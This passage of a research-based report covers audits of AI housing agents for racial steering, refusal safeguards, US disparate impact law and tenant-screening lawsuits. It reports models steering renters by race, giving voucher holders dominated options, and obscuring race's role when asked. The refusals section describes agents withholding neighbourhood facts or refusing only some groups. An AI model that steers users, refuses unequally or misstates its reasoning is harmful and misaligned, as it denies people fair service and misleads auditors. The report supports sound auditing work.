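| B | $2,400 | 35 minutes | 1 |
| C | $2,750 | 20 minutes | 1 |

Flat B strictly dominates Flat A because it is cheaper and closer. On these three criteria, nobody has a reason to choose A, although A might still have better light or a better landlord. The auditor can conclude this without deciding how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth. Neither B nor C dominates the other, since B is cheaper and C is closer, and a renter could reasonably prefer either.

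The models kept to the renters' limits but often chose badly within them. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Lo ran on all 150 renters, broke a stated limit in 1.8% of its recommendations. But 39% of its recommendations were strictly dominated by another flat on the list, which was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. Random picks would have had a rate of 55%. The rate depends on how many suitable flats the list contains, so 39% isn't a general property of the model. When Lo varied the lists, the rate ranged from 18% to 51%.

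The renter's identity had little to do with these mistakes. Lo compared requests that included a name or a voucher with requests that had no such cue, looking at strict dominance, rent, commute and broken limits. There were 36 comparisons for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12 for Claude Opus 5. After correction for multiple comparisons, 47 of the 48 showed no significant difference. In the other, Claude recommended slightly cheaper homes to voucher holders.

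Lo also looked for steering directly by comparing the income, rents and racial make-up of the census tracts (small statistical areas) where the recommended flats were. None of these 105 comparisons was significant after correction. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical share of Black residents was 4.7% for both renters with white names and renters with Black names.

However, Lo's listings left little room for steering, because hardly any were in mostly Black districts. They came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the New York market. The typical recommended flat was in a tract where the median household income was about $158,000 and 38% of residents were non-white. In the typical New York tract, the median household income was $82,000 and 76% of residents were non-white.

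### Why the two audits disagree

Lo suggests that steering may happen when a model decides where to look, which a fixed list prevents. This is plausible, but two other studies suggest that a model can still respond to who the user is when it is given a fixed list.

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) tested restaurant recommendations from five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version of the test, the models chose ten restaurants from the same list of 100 real restaurants for every user. The prompt stated the user's income, age, sex and whether they were a local or a tourist, but not their race. The restaurants recommended to the highest-income users were more than twice as expensive as those recommended to the lowest-income users.

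Jung and colleagues did vary race. They gave models a fixed list of 20 neighbourhoods per city and measured how much more the models favoured better-off neighbourhoods for white users than for Black users. Within a model family, larger models tended to show more bias. However, the models had little information about each neighbourhood beyond its reputation, whereas Lo's listings of flats gave rents and commute times.

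Both studies stated the user's traits outright, as Samad and colleagues did with race, while Lo used names, a less direct cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, explicit statements and past conversations across seven models, and found that highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtler ones.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) also found that models' neighbourhood recommendations for New York, Los Angeles and Chicago changed most when users stated their race, less when they mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation that mainly serves it, and hardly at all with dialect. When users wrote "keep in mind, I am Black", the models recommended areas with far more Black residents. Lo's finding of no difference between names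 may therefore not hold when users state their race.

Newer models may also steer less, but the evidence is thin and one anecdote points the other way. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that Elizabeth Delmelle, a professor of city planning, asked ChatGPT in April 2026 where in Philadelphia to raise small children. It warned against parts of the Kingsessing area. When Delmelle added that the family was Black and asked whether that changed the advice, it described Kingsessing as a potentially wonderful place to live. This was a single conversation, and her question invited a different answer.

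The choice of city probably explains less. Samad and colleagues found some steering in New York too, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to recommend areas with more Black residents to Black buyers once the prompt included preferences (ρ = 0.38). But GPT-4o showed no significant correlation for Black or Hispanic buyers there, so Lo may have combined a city and a model developer for which the effect was already weak.

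The fixed list and the weaker cue are the best-supported explanations, and they may reinforce each other. No published comparison separates their effects, because Lo's audit differs from the earlier one in all these respects.

Lo proposes an experiment to isolate the effect of the list. The auditor tests the same renters and cues at three levels of freedom, where the model ranks a fixed list, searches an index of listings, or names neighbourhoods without a list. If a gap appears only when the model chooses the area, developers could reduce steering by using ordinary software to select the listings and the model only to rank them.

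To separate the other explanations, the auditor should combine these three levels with five cues (none, a white name, a Black name, stated white and stated Black), two cities and two models. Chicago and New York would make a useful contrast. The older model could be Llama 3.1, which anyone can still run because Meta released its weights. With 150 renters in each city and three runs of every combination, the experiment would take 27,000 calls, about four times as many as in Lo's main run.

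The fixed lists would need flats from every part of each city. The auditor would also have to use one measure throughout, such as the share of Black residents in the recommended areas, and test the difference between the Black and white versions of each request. If a gap appeared when the request stated race, even with a fixed list, but not when a name signaled it, even in an open search, that would show that the cue explains the disagreement.

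### Adapting to a voucher or giving worse service

A voucher limits which rents are feasible, so Lo's rule allows the agent to change its recommendations for a voucher holder, but only to flats that no other suitable flat dominates. In the three-flat example, suppose the voucher covers rents up to $2,700. The agent is right to drop Flat C and recommend Flat B. If it recommends Flat B to other renters with the same limit but Flat A to the voucher holder, it gives the voucher holder worse service.

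Strict dominance can't detect steering between two good options. Suppose Flat B is in a mostly Black district and Flat C is in a mostly white one. All the renters make the same request, and the agent recommends B to every Black renter and C to every white renter. Neither flat dominates the other, so the dominance rate is zero for both groups, even though the agent is steering every renter. An audit therefore has to record the district of each recommended flat as well as its quality.

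These two measures can also conflict. When a renter mentioned a voucher, Claude Opus 5 recommended slightly cheaper flats in tracts where the median income was about $5,900 lower and the share of non-white residents about two percentage points higher. The differences between tracts weren't significant after correction. But cheaper flats in Lo's sample tend to be in poorer areas, so the lower rents and poorer tracts may reflect the same shift. An auditor would call that shift adaptation based on rent, but might call it steering based on the opportunity index.

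Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem with restaurants, because users with high incomes can afford to spend more. They repeated the test with the same generous budget in every prompt, so ability to pay could not explain any differences that remained. Eight of the 13 significant differences between groups remained, and users with the highest incomes still got restaurants that cost about $13 more per visit than those for users with the lowest incomes.

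A housing auditor can use the same method by pairing the voucher holder with a renter who has no voucher but states the same maximum rent. If the agent suggests the same flats to both, it is responding to the rent limit. If it suggests flats to the voucher holder that are in poorer areas, or that are worse than others on the list in some respects and better in none, it is responding to the voucher itself.

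Race never limits which homes are feasible, so a Black renter and a white renter with the same request should get the same areas. The case is harder when a user asks to live among people of the same background. Kantharuban and colleagues treat an explicit statement of race as a sign that the user may want it taken into account, but even then the recommendations were often poor. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the study's three cities, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro contained over half.

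The auditor can't determine whether the model is steering by asking it. When Kantharuban and colleagues asked whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations, the answers tended to obscure the effect of race. Whether the law forbids a renter's own agent from steering is a separate question.

### Refusing to discuss neighbourhoods

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to refuse questions about who lives in an area. Zillow says its app in ChatGPT shouldn't answer requests for "predominantly Hispanic areas" or for neighbourhoods "away from families". If a request breaks fair housing rules, ChatGPT explains the problem and suggests another wording. A separate program checks each neighbourhood description and removes any it flags, for example for calling an area "perfect for" a protected group. Some protection of this kind is necessary, since a general model can break the rules without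 it. *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (2024) includes an example in which GPT-4o does so.

Such filters can stop open requests for segregation, but they would probably miss the steering that Samad and colleagues found in Chicago. The family asked for good schools, parks and safety, and the model replied with five ZIP codes. Neither message is objectionable. The steering is visible only when someone compares the Black family's ZIP codes with the white family's, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't do. Zillow also runs a set of test queries, ranging from "white neighborhoods" to requests for homes with accessible features. These queries would detect steering only if they included matched requests from different users.

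Refusals can also withhold information that renters need. A parent may want to know about the local schools, and someone with limited English may want to live near people who speak their language. If one AI agent won't answer, they will probably ask another. Similarly, according to Delmelle in The Pennsylvania Gazette, fair housing law restricts what human estate agents can say about an area, so buyers look for franker opinions on sites such as Reddit. The Reddit thread Delmelle read contained many conflicting views of one Philadelphia neighbourhood, whereas ChatGPT gave a single confident verdict.

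Lo expected that identity cues might make models more guarded, but a keyword search found no refusals in any group. This is weak evidence about how models answer questions about neighbourhoods, because the renters in the test asked for flats from a list and had no reason to ask about the area.

An auditor can test for unequal refusals by having both testers ask the same question, such as which local primary schools have places, and recording who gets an answer. An agent that refuses everyone isn't steering, but it may not be useful. An agent that answers the white tester but gives the Hispanic tester a statement about fair housing is treating them unequally, even if its developer added the refusal to prevent discrimination. A better design gives every user the same facts about rents, travel times and schools, and lets them decide whether an area is safe or suitable for a family.

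## What disparate impact law requires, and where it still applies

An AI leasing agent can treat every matched pair of applicants identically and still break US housing law, because a neutral rule may have an unjustified disparate impact on a protected group. As of December 2026, landlords can still be liable for such an impact, although HUD now prioritizes intentional discrimination and wants to delete its disparate impact regulation. For most other purchases, federal law requires proof of intent to discriminate.

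### HUD's three-step test

The regulation divides a disparate impact case into three steps, which appear in eCFR's *Discriminatory effect prohibited*, the government's online text:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
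3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice could serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Suppose a landlord's agent rejects everyone with a credit score below 650. A plaintiff would have to show that this cut-off excludes more Black applicants than white ones. The landlord would have to show that it needs the cut-off to get the rent paid, and the regulation bars hypothetical or speculative justifications. The landlord's defence would be weak if the cut-off were a vendor's default setting that nobody had checked against payment records.

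A practice also has a discriminatory effect if it creates or reinforces segregation. For example, a letting company's search assistant might suggest flats near the homes of the user's friends. Selecting flats this way doesn't use race, but in a segregated city a user's friends often live in areas where most people share the user's race, so the suggestions would tend to keep Black and white renters apart.

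### The limits that the Supreme Court set

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas non-profit had sued the Texas agency that distributes tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that it kept such housing out of white suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white.

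The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court majority read that phrase as referring to the consequences of an action, not its motive. It also relied on the act's 1988 amendments. Nine federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims by then, and Congress added three exemptions that would have been pointless if such claims did not exist. One exemption lets landlords turn away people convicted of making or dealing illegal drugs, so an auditor should count an agent's rejections on that ground separately from its rejections for other convictions.

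The Court also limited these claims. A plaintiff can't rely on a statistical gap alone and must identify a policy that causes it. The Court called this requirement robust causality, and reasoned that without it defendants might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. Defendants must also have room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The non-profit won on the legal principle, but the trial court ruled against it in 2016 because it hadn't identified a specific policy behind the gap.

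Appeals courts differ on how much proof of causation they expect. The Fifth Circuit dismissed a case against Dallas-area landlords who refused housing vouchers. According to Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the judges considered the Supreme Court's language stricter than HUD's regulation and found that the complaint lacked facts that could show robust causation. In 2018, the Fourth Circuit was more receptive to a challenge to a Virginia mobile home park that required every adult to prove lawful residence in the United States. The plaintiffs' figures suggested that this rule would exclude Latinos about ten times as often as other people, which the court accepted as a sufficient causal link at that stage. *Pleading for Housing Justice* (Morris-Sammons, 2025) criticises the causation requirement for leading courts to ignore the history behind segregation.

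When a landlord uses an AI agent, it can be unclear what counts as a policy. A written credit score cut-off of 650 clearly does. If the landlord tells the agent to "pick reliable tenants", the landlord could argue that there is no policy, only many separate judgements. A similar argument helped Walmart defeat a class action in 2011 on behalf of about 1.5 million women, whose local managers had decided their pay and promotions. But one model with one set of instructions decides much more uniformly than thousands of managers do, so a court could reasonably treat the whole agent as one policy. A plaintiff would still be safer identifying the factor that causes the gap in outcomes.

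### Why paired tests measure treatment

A paired test can't reveal disparate impact because it removes the differences between groups through which a neutral rule does harm. A group's overall pass rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is within it:

group's pass rate = sum, over all profiles, of (share of the group with that profile × pass rate for that profile)

A profile here means everything relevant about an applicant, such as income and credit score, except the protected characteristic. Both testers in a pair have the same profile, so the test compares only their chances of passing. If those chances differ, the agent is treating the testers differently. Disparate impact comes from differences in the share of each group that has a given profile, which a test with matched testers cannot detect.

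A hypothetical leasing agent requires applicants to earn at least 2.5 times the rent and have a credit score of at least 650. An auditor sends it 400 matched pairs of testers, each with one typically white name and one typically Black name. The agent accepts both testers when they meet the two rules and rejects both when they don't, so the audit finds no disparate treatment.

The auditor then runs 2,000 realistic applications through a test copy of the agent, 1,000 from white renters and 1,000 from Black renters. The agent passes 620 of the white applicants (62%) and 450 of the Black applicants (45%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 0.73.

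The applications aren't paired, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. The auditor can use a two-proportion test instead, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same overall pass rate of 53.5%:

z = (0.62 − 0.45) / √(0.535 × 0.465 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.17 / 0.0223 = 7.6

Chance would almost never produce a z of 7.6. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 13 to 21 percentage points.

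Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and auditors often borrow this "four-fifths rule". It isn't a legal threshold in housing, and it can mislead. If an agent passed 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.92, well above 0.8, but the agent would be rejecting Black applicants at five times the rate of white applicants. The auditor should report both pass rates as well as the ratio.

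A gap of 17 points is still only a statistical disparity. To find its cause, the auditor reruns the same 2,000 applications with one rule switched off at a time:

| Rules in force | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and credit score | 62% | 45% | 17 points |
| Credit score only | 66% | 49% | 17 points |
| Income only | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

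Removing the credit rule cuts the gap to four points, but removing the income rule doesn't change it. This comparison links the disparity to a specific policy, which is much closer to what the Supreme Court asked for.

The result also depends on where the applications come from. A landlord can reuse old ones after removing personal details, but few landlords record applicants' race. The auditor can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as lenders and their regulators have done, although these estimates are often wrong for individuals. Old applications may also understate the gap. If the agent tells every enquirer about the cut-off in its first message, many people with low scores will never apply, and those who do will be unusually well qualified. An outside group can instead invent applicants whose incomes, household sizes and credit scores follow local survey data.

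### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

The landlord in the example would probably defend the credit rule as a way to avoid tenants who miss rent. To answer that defence, the plaintiff needs another rule that also does this but excludes fewer Black applicants. Software makes the search cheap, since the auditor can change the agent's instructions and rerun the same applications. Suppose the auditor keeps the income rule and tries two alternatives to the credit rule:

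| Credit rule | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio | Accepted tenants who miss rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 650 | 62% | 45% | 0.73 | 6% |
| Score of 600 | 70% | 59% | 0.84 | 8% |
| Score of 650, or a year of rent paid on time | 72% | 65% | 0.90 | 6% |

Accepting a good rent history is clearly the better alternative. It lets in more applicants from both groups and narrows the gap, with no increase in missed rent. A cut-off of 600 is more debatable because it costs the landlord something. HUD's current regulation does not specify how well an alternative has to work. A version HUD adopted in 2020, which never took effect, would have required the alternative to be equally effective without materially greater costs.

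The figures for missed rent are the hardest to obtain, because a landlord doesn't know how rejected applicants would have paid. Tenants accepted as exceptions and similar buildings with a lower cut-off provide some evidence. An auditor who tries dozens of rules may find one that looks good only by luck. To guard against this, the auditor can search for a rule using half of the applications and check it on the other half.

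Any alternative has to apply to everyone. Lowering the cut-off to 600 only for Black applicants would narrow the gap, but it would itself be disparate treatment.

### Can software discriminate intentionally?

Lawyers disagree about whether it is disparate treatment when an agent reacts to a racial cue by giving matched testers different answers. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court described disparate treatment cases as ones in which the defendant had "a discriminatory intent or motive", and software has no motive in the ordinary sense.

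The argument that an agent's screening by race is disparate treatment rests on the words "because of race" in the Fair Housing Act. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted similar words in employment law by asking whether the outcome would change if one thing about the person changed, which is also what a paired test checks. A defendant doesn't have to be hostile to a group. In 1991, the Court ruled that a battery maker had intentionally discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, even though it said it wanted to protect their future children. On this reasoning, a landlord who uses an agent that screens by race is using a racial criterion, whatever the landlord's motive.

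But the battery maker's managers chose their rule, whereas a landlord who told the agent to ignore race did not, and the developer probably didn't either. In a 1979 case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, the Supreme Court ruled that legislators' knowledge that the preference would mostly benefit men did not make it intentional discrimination against women. Discriminatory purpose meant choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not in spite of it. Someone who applies this reasoning would treat an association that a model picked up from its training text as an accident, and therefore a matter for disparate impact law.

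The argument for disparate treatment seems stronger when the cue is a stated race or a name, and stronger still if the landlord has seen audit results and kept using the agent. The 1979 case concerned a sex-neutral rule, whereas an agent that reacts to race isn't neutral. The argument is weaker for dialect, because a model may be responding to the language itself, as one apparently did in Tonneau and colleagues' study. That is closer to a neutral rule with unequal effects. Vicarious liability law governs whose intent counts when a landlord relies on a developer's software.

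The classification matters because, under HUD's regulation, a business justification is no defence to intentional discrimination, and because the federal retreat from disparate impact leaves disparate treatment claims intact. If a court required human intent, a renter could still bring an impact claim, and the landlord would struggle to explain why the agent needed to react to applicants' names. However, the renter would have to prove that the reaction harmed the protected group as a whole. Under the same ruling, a used-car buyer might have no federal claim.

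### The federal retreat

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In September 2025, HUD announced that it would prioritize cases of intentional discrimination. It also withdrew its 2016 guidance on proving disparate impact after *Inclusive Communities*, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026).

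On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the three-step test and leave disparate impact to the courts. The department had introduced the test in 2013, tried to narrow it in 2020 and restored it in 2023. It gave the public 30 days to comment instead of the usual 60, saying the deletion would not affect anyone's rights or obligations.

The proposal does not appear to be final as of early December 2026, so the test remains in force. In August, HUD (2026) still called the deletion a proposal and added a plan to remove similar provisions from its rules for organisations that receive HUD funding. Comments on that addition closed on 9 October, according to Williams (2026) of the National Low Income Housing Coalition. A separate court challenge may also affect the 2023 rule. HUD won in the trial court, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate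 impact rule* (2026) reports that the case went to a federal appeals court.

Deleting the regulation would not end disparate impact claims in housing, because HUD can't overrule the Supreme Court. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that the department doesn't claim such liability is invalid. But the Court never decided what each side has to prove. Texas asked it to and it declined, as HUD (2023) explained when it restored the test. Without the regulation, each appeals court would set its own standard, and the same leasing agent might be lawful in Texas but unlawful in Virginia.

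The change has gone further in lending. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and opponents have challenged the removal in court. On 12 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the act covers only intentional discrimination. The lawyers de Kervor and Levine point out that such opinions don't bind judges. In 2025, a federal appeals court in New York upheld a disparate impact verdict against a mortgage lender under both the credit act and the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court declined to hear the lender's appeal in 2026.

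### The arguments over the retreat

The main constitutional argument for the retreat is that disparate impact law pushes people towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. A landlord who fears a lawsuit over unequal pass rates has a reason to adjust decisions until the rates match. In June, Office of Legal Counsel (2026) found federal hiring guidelines, including the document that contains the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional. The Justice Department said in its press release, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race.

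HUD's August notice also says that an organisation may not know its outcomes are unequal until it investigates, so it has to pay for an analysis and start thinking about race to protect itself. This is true of the invented landlord, who would never have discovered the 17-point gap without estimating the race of 2,000 applicants.

In 2015, the Supreme Court limited disparate impact claims out of concern about quotas, but did not abolish them. It also allowed race-neutral changes made with an awareness of race. Accepting a year of on-time rent is such a change, because the auditor uses race to measure the rule's effect and the agent never uses it to decide who gets a flat.

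Supporters of the retreat also object that the law presumes guilt. In its January proposal, HUD wrote that its regulations "imposed a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulation's text, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a practice caused a discriminatory effect and then allows the defendant to justify the practice.

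HUD's better argument is that the regulation is of limited use. Courts stopped deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in 2024, and the regulation's test does not reflect recent case law. A landlord in Texas who read only the regulation would be misled about what a plaintiff has to prove there. But HUD could fix this by updating the text, and a shared starting point has some value even if judges can depart from it.

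Opponents reply that the law hasn't changed, and NCLC attributes the proposal to the executive order instead. The August notice relies heavily on a 2001 Supreme Court decision that the civil rights statute for federally funded programmes prohibits only intentional discrimination. That statute has no equivalent of the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", so the decision doesn't settle anything about the Act.

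Disparate impact claims can also expose discrimination that a defendant has disguised. The Justice Department seems to accept part of this reasoning. De Kervor and Levine note that, in its July 2025 guidance, the department warned funding recipients that neutral criteria can be "unlawful proxies" when they correlate with protected characteristics. Under that standard, even officials who reject disparate impact might find a leasing agent's postcode rule suspect.

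### How the states have responded

State law matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will enforce them. The guidance covers housing and lending, among other fields, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026).

HUD's September 2025 guidance threatened to cut off state and local partner agencies that kept pursuing certain kinds of cases, including those about source of income. The guidance also bars partner agencies from bringing disparate impact claims, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia announced a lawsuit over the guidance in March 2026, according to Orrick's *Coalition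 of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026).

State legislatures and regulators have taken different approaches to disparate impact in lending. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a trade association of consumer lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. California has long recognised disparate impact liability in housing under its own statute. Meeting federal requirements may therefore not be enough for an agent that screens tenants nationwide.

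### Ordinary purchases

Federal law covers much less when people use an agent to buy a car, sell a sofa or book a room:

| Federal law | Transactions covered | Traits covered | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1981 | Contracts of any kind | Race, including ancestry, and non-citizen status | No |
| Section 1982 | Buying, selling and renting property, including goods | Race, including ancestry | Courts generally require intent |
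| Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and entertainment venues | Race, colour, religion and national origin | Unsettled |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Loans and other credit | Several, including race, sex, marital status and age | Disputed |

Section 1981 is the broadest of these laws, but it requires proof of intentional discrimination. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the plaintiff must also show that the other party would have acted differently if not for race. Paired tests suit this requirement well. Evidence like the higher prices that Ayres and Siegelman found car dealers offering to Black men could support a claim, but the much smaller gap they found for white women could not, because Section 1981 doesn't cover sex.

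The same limits would apply to an agent that suggested lower offers for a bicycle when the seller was Black or a woman, as GPT-4 did in Salinas and colleagues' experiment. A Black seller might have a claim under Section 1981 or 1982 if a court accepted that software can discriminate intentionally, but a white woman would need a state law that covered her claim.

Title II does not cover most shops, and private plaintiffs who sue under it can get a court order but not damages. It also exempts lodgings with no more than five rooms for rent in a building where the owner lives, so many Airbnb hosts who share their homes are probably exempt. Section 1981 can still apply to them.

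In these transactions, federal law mostly does not prohibit neutral rules that hurt one racial group. Suppose a furniture seller's agent sets delivery charges by postcode and Black customers pay more on average. If nobody chose the postcodes because of race, Section 1981 offers no remedy. The main exception is disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars businesses open to the public from using eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary.

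State law fills some of the gaps. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to every kind of business, protects many more traits, including sex, and provides damages of at least $4,000 for a violation. But it generally requires intent, so it would help the white woman selling the bicycle more than the customers paying for delivery. New Jersey's civil rights agency went further in December 2025, adopting disparate impact regulations that cover businesses open to the public as well as housing and lending.

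Some laws address personalised prices directly. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. Sellers can still charge different prices, but the notice gives buyers and auditors a reason to compare them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2022, it alleged that a group of car dealerships had charged Black and Latino buyers more in fees and interest, and the group agreed to pay over $3.3 million. In January 2025, the commission's staff reported that pricing companies can use details such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements to set individual prices. A seller who advertises one price and secretly charges some customers more may be deceiving them, whatever trait the price depends on. An auditor who finds this should report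 it even if the price depends on the customer's brand of phone rather than their race.

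## What the tenant-screening cases decided

The two lawsuits that have done most to test how these rules apply to tenant-screening software were both against SafeRent Solutions, which was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions when the first began. The company won the first case, over a criminal-records filter, and settled the second, over a score meant to predict how well a tenant will perform. Plaintiffs have also sued over a leasing chatbot and over the system that chooses which Facebook users see an advertisement.

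| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Furthest stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic | Criminal-records filter | Trial and appeal | The company won |
| Louis v. SafeRent | Tenant score | Motion to dismiss | The discrimination claims survived, then the company settled |
| Open Communities v. Harbor Group | Leasing chatbot | Settlement | No ruling on whether the chatbot broke the law |
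| United States v. Meta | Targeting and delivery of housing advertisements | Settlement | No ruling on whether the system broke the law |
| Equal Rights Center v. Meta | Delivery of college advertisements | Motion to dismiss | The claims survived |

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. A decision to let the case proceed therefore doesn't establish what the company did. A settlement sets no precedent, although its terms show what the company was willing to change.

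### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. She applied for a flat in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. Metropolitan refused her, writing that its outside screening service had denied her tenancy and that her SafeRent Score was below its minimum. Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with a high crime rate.

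Monica Douglas, who is also Black and had a voucher, applied to a different landlord. SafeRent's report included a "deny" comment that cited her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. She appealed with the help of a local housing group, and the landlord eventually accepted her.

The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800. An algorithm calculates it from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions, weighting each factor by how well it predicts a tenant's performance. The landlord chooses a minimum score, and SafeRent returns "accept", "decline" or "accept with conditions". According to the plaintiffs, landlords chose the minimum without being able to change the algorithm or see its weights.

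Louis, Douglas and a local charity that helps voucher holders find homes sued in 2022. Their main complaint was that the score ignored vouchers. A voucher covers most of the rent, so old credit card debt predicts missed rent less well for voucher holders than for other tenants. The plaintiffs argued that the score disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants, in breach of the Fair Housing Act, and that it violated Massachusetts's ban on discrimination by source of income.

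The plaintiffs relied on the landlords' letters and national credit statistics, and used no testers. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. About 45% of Black consumers had subprime scores, compared with 18% of white consumers. Paired testers would have added little, because the plaintiffs did not allege that SafeRent gave different scores to people with the same history.

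In January 2023, the federal government filed a statement of interest, a brief in a case to which it is not a party. The Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* summarises the government's position that the text of the Fair Housing Act and earlier cases support applying the act to companies that screen tenants.

SafeRent replied that it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. Judge Angel Kelley rejected this argument in her *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (26 July 2023). She reasoned that the act forbids making a home unavailable because of race and does not limit that rule to people who make the final decision. The complaint also plausibly described SafeRent as having the power to make that decision in practice. It alleged that SafeRent alone controlled the scoring, that landlords relied on the result, and that the company marketed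 its product as a way to "automate human judgment".

The defendants also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on how many Black and Hispanic applicants had been refused housing. Metropolitan argued that national credit scores were not evidence about the people who applied to its buildings. Kelley found it enough for a complaint to infer that if a low credit score makes refusal more likely, and Black and Hispanic people are more likely to have one, a policy that relies on credit will probably exclude more of them. Because SafeRent kept its weights secret, she did not hold the missing detail against the plaintiffs. She also found it irrelevant that the defendants had not created the underlying inequality in wealth, because they had chosen to rely on it.

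The plaintiffs might not have been able to prove that inference at trial. They sued on behalf of Black and Hispanic voucher holders. All voucher holders have low incomes, so the racial gap in credit scores could be smaller among them than in the whole population. To measure it, the plaintiffs would have needed SafeRent's records of scores and refusals. SafeRent could also have tried to show that its score predicted missed rent among voucher holders, which the court had not yet examined.

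Kelley let the state discrimination claims proceed with the federal ones, partly because Massachusetts also forbids helping others discriminate. She dismissed the claims under the state's consumer protection law because conduct generally has to be egregious to be unfair under that law, and the plaintiffs had not alleged anything egregious about how SafeRent created or sold the score.

SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement that November. *AI + Tenant Screening*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports the same figure. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants who use vouchers, unless an outside organisation that the plaintiffs accept has validated the scoring model. Landlords can still buy the underlying credit and eviction records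 and judge those themselves. The validation requirement is most relevant to auditors, because it makes an independent test a condition of scoring voucher users or making recommendations about them.

### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

An accident in 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo with a brain injury, unable to walk or talk. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home and live with his mother and court-appointed conservator, Carmen Arroyo. She asked to move to a two-bedroom flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut. WinnResidential, which managed the building, screened her son with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product and turned him down because of a criminal record.

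The on-site manager could not tell Arroyo what the record was, and she learned only in December that it was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. The charge was withdrawn the following April. WinnResidential let her son move in during June 2017, 14 months after he applied. It then paid $50,000 to settle a complaint to the state's human rights commission and agreed to train its staff.

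CrimSAFE searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records. The landlord first fills in a grid of 36 kinds of offence, each divided into felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. In every cell, the landlord enters how many years back the search should go, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE leaves out any record outside these settings.

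The filter can help applicants whose offences are old or minor. For the same pool of applicants, a cheaper CoreLogic product without the filter found records for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported records for 6%, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023). By default, everyone who used CrimSAFE could open the full records, but WinnResidential had restricted access to senior managers because it feared that leasing staff would let their commissions influence decisions. The manager who dealt with Arroyo therefore saw the words "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to check that the records applied and follow the building's own policies. She told Arroyo that the application had failed.

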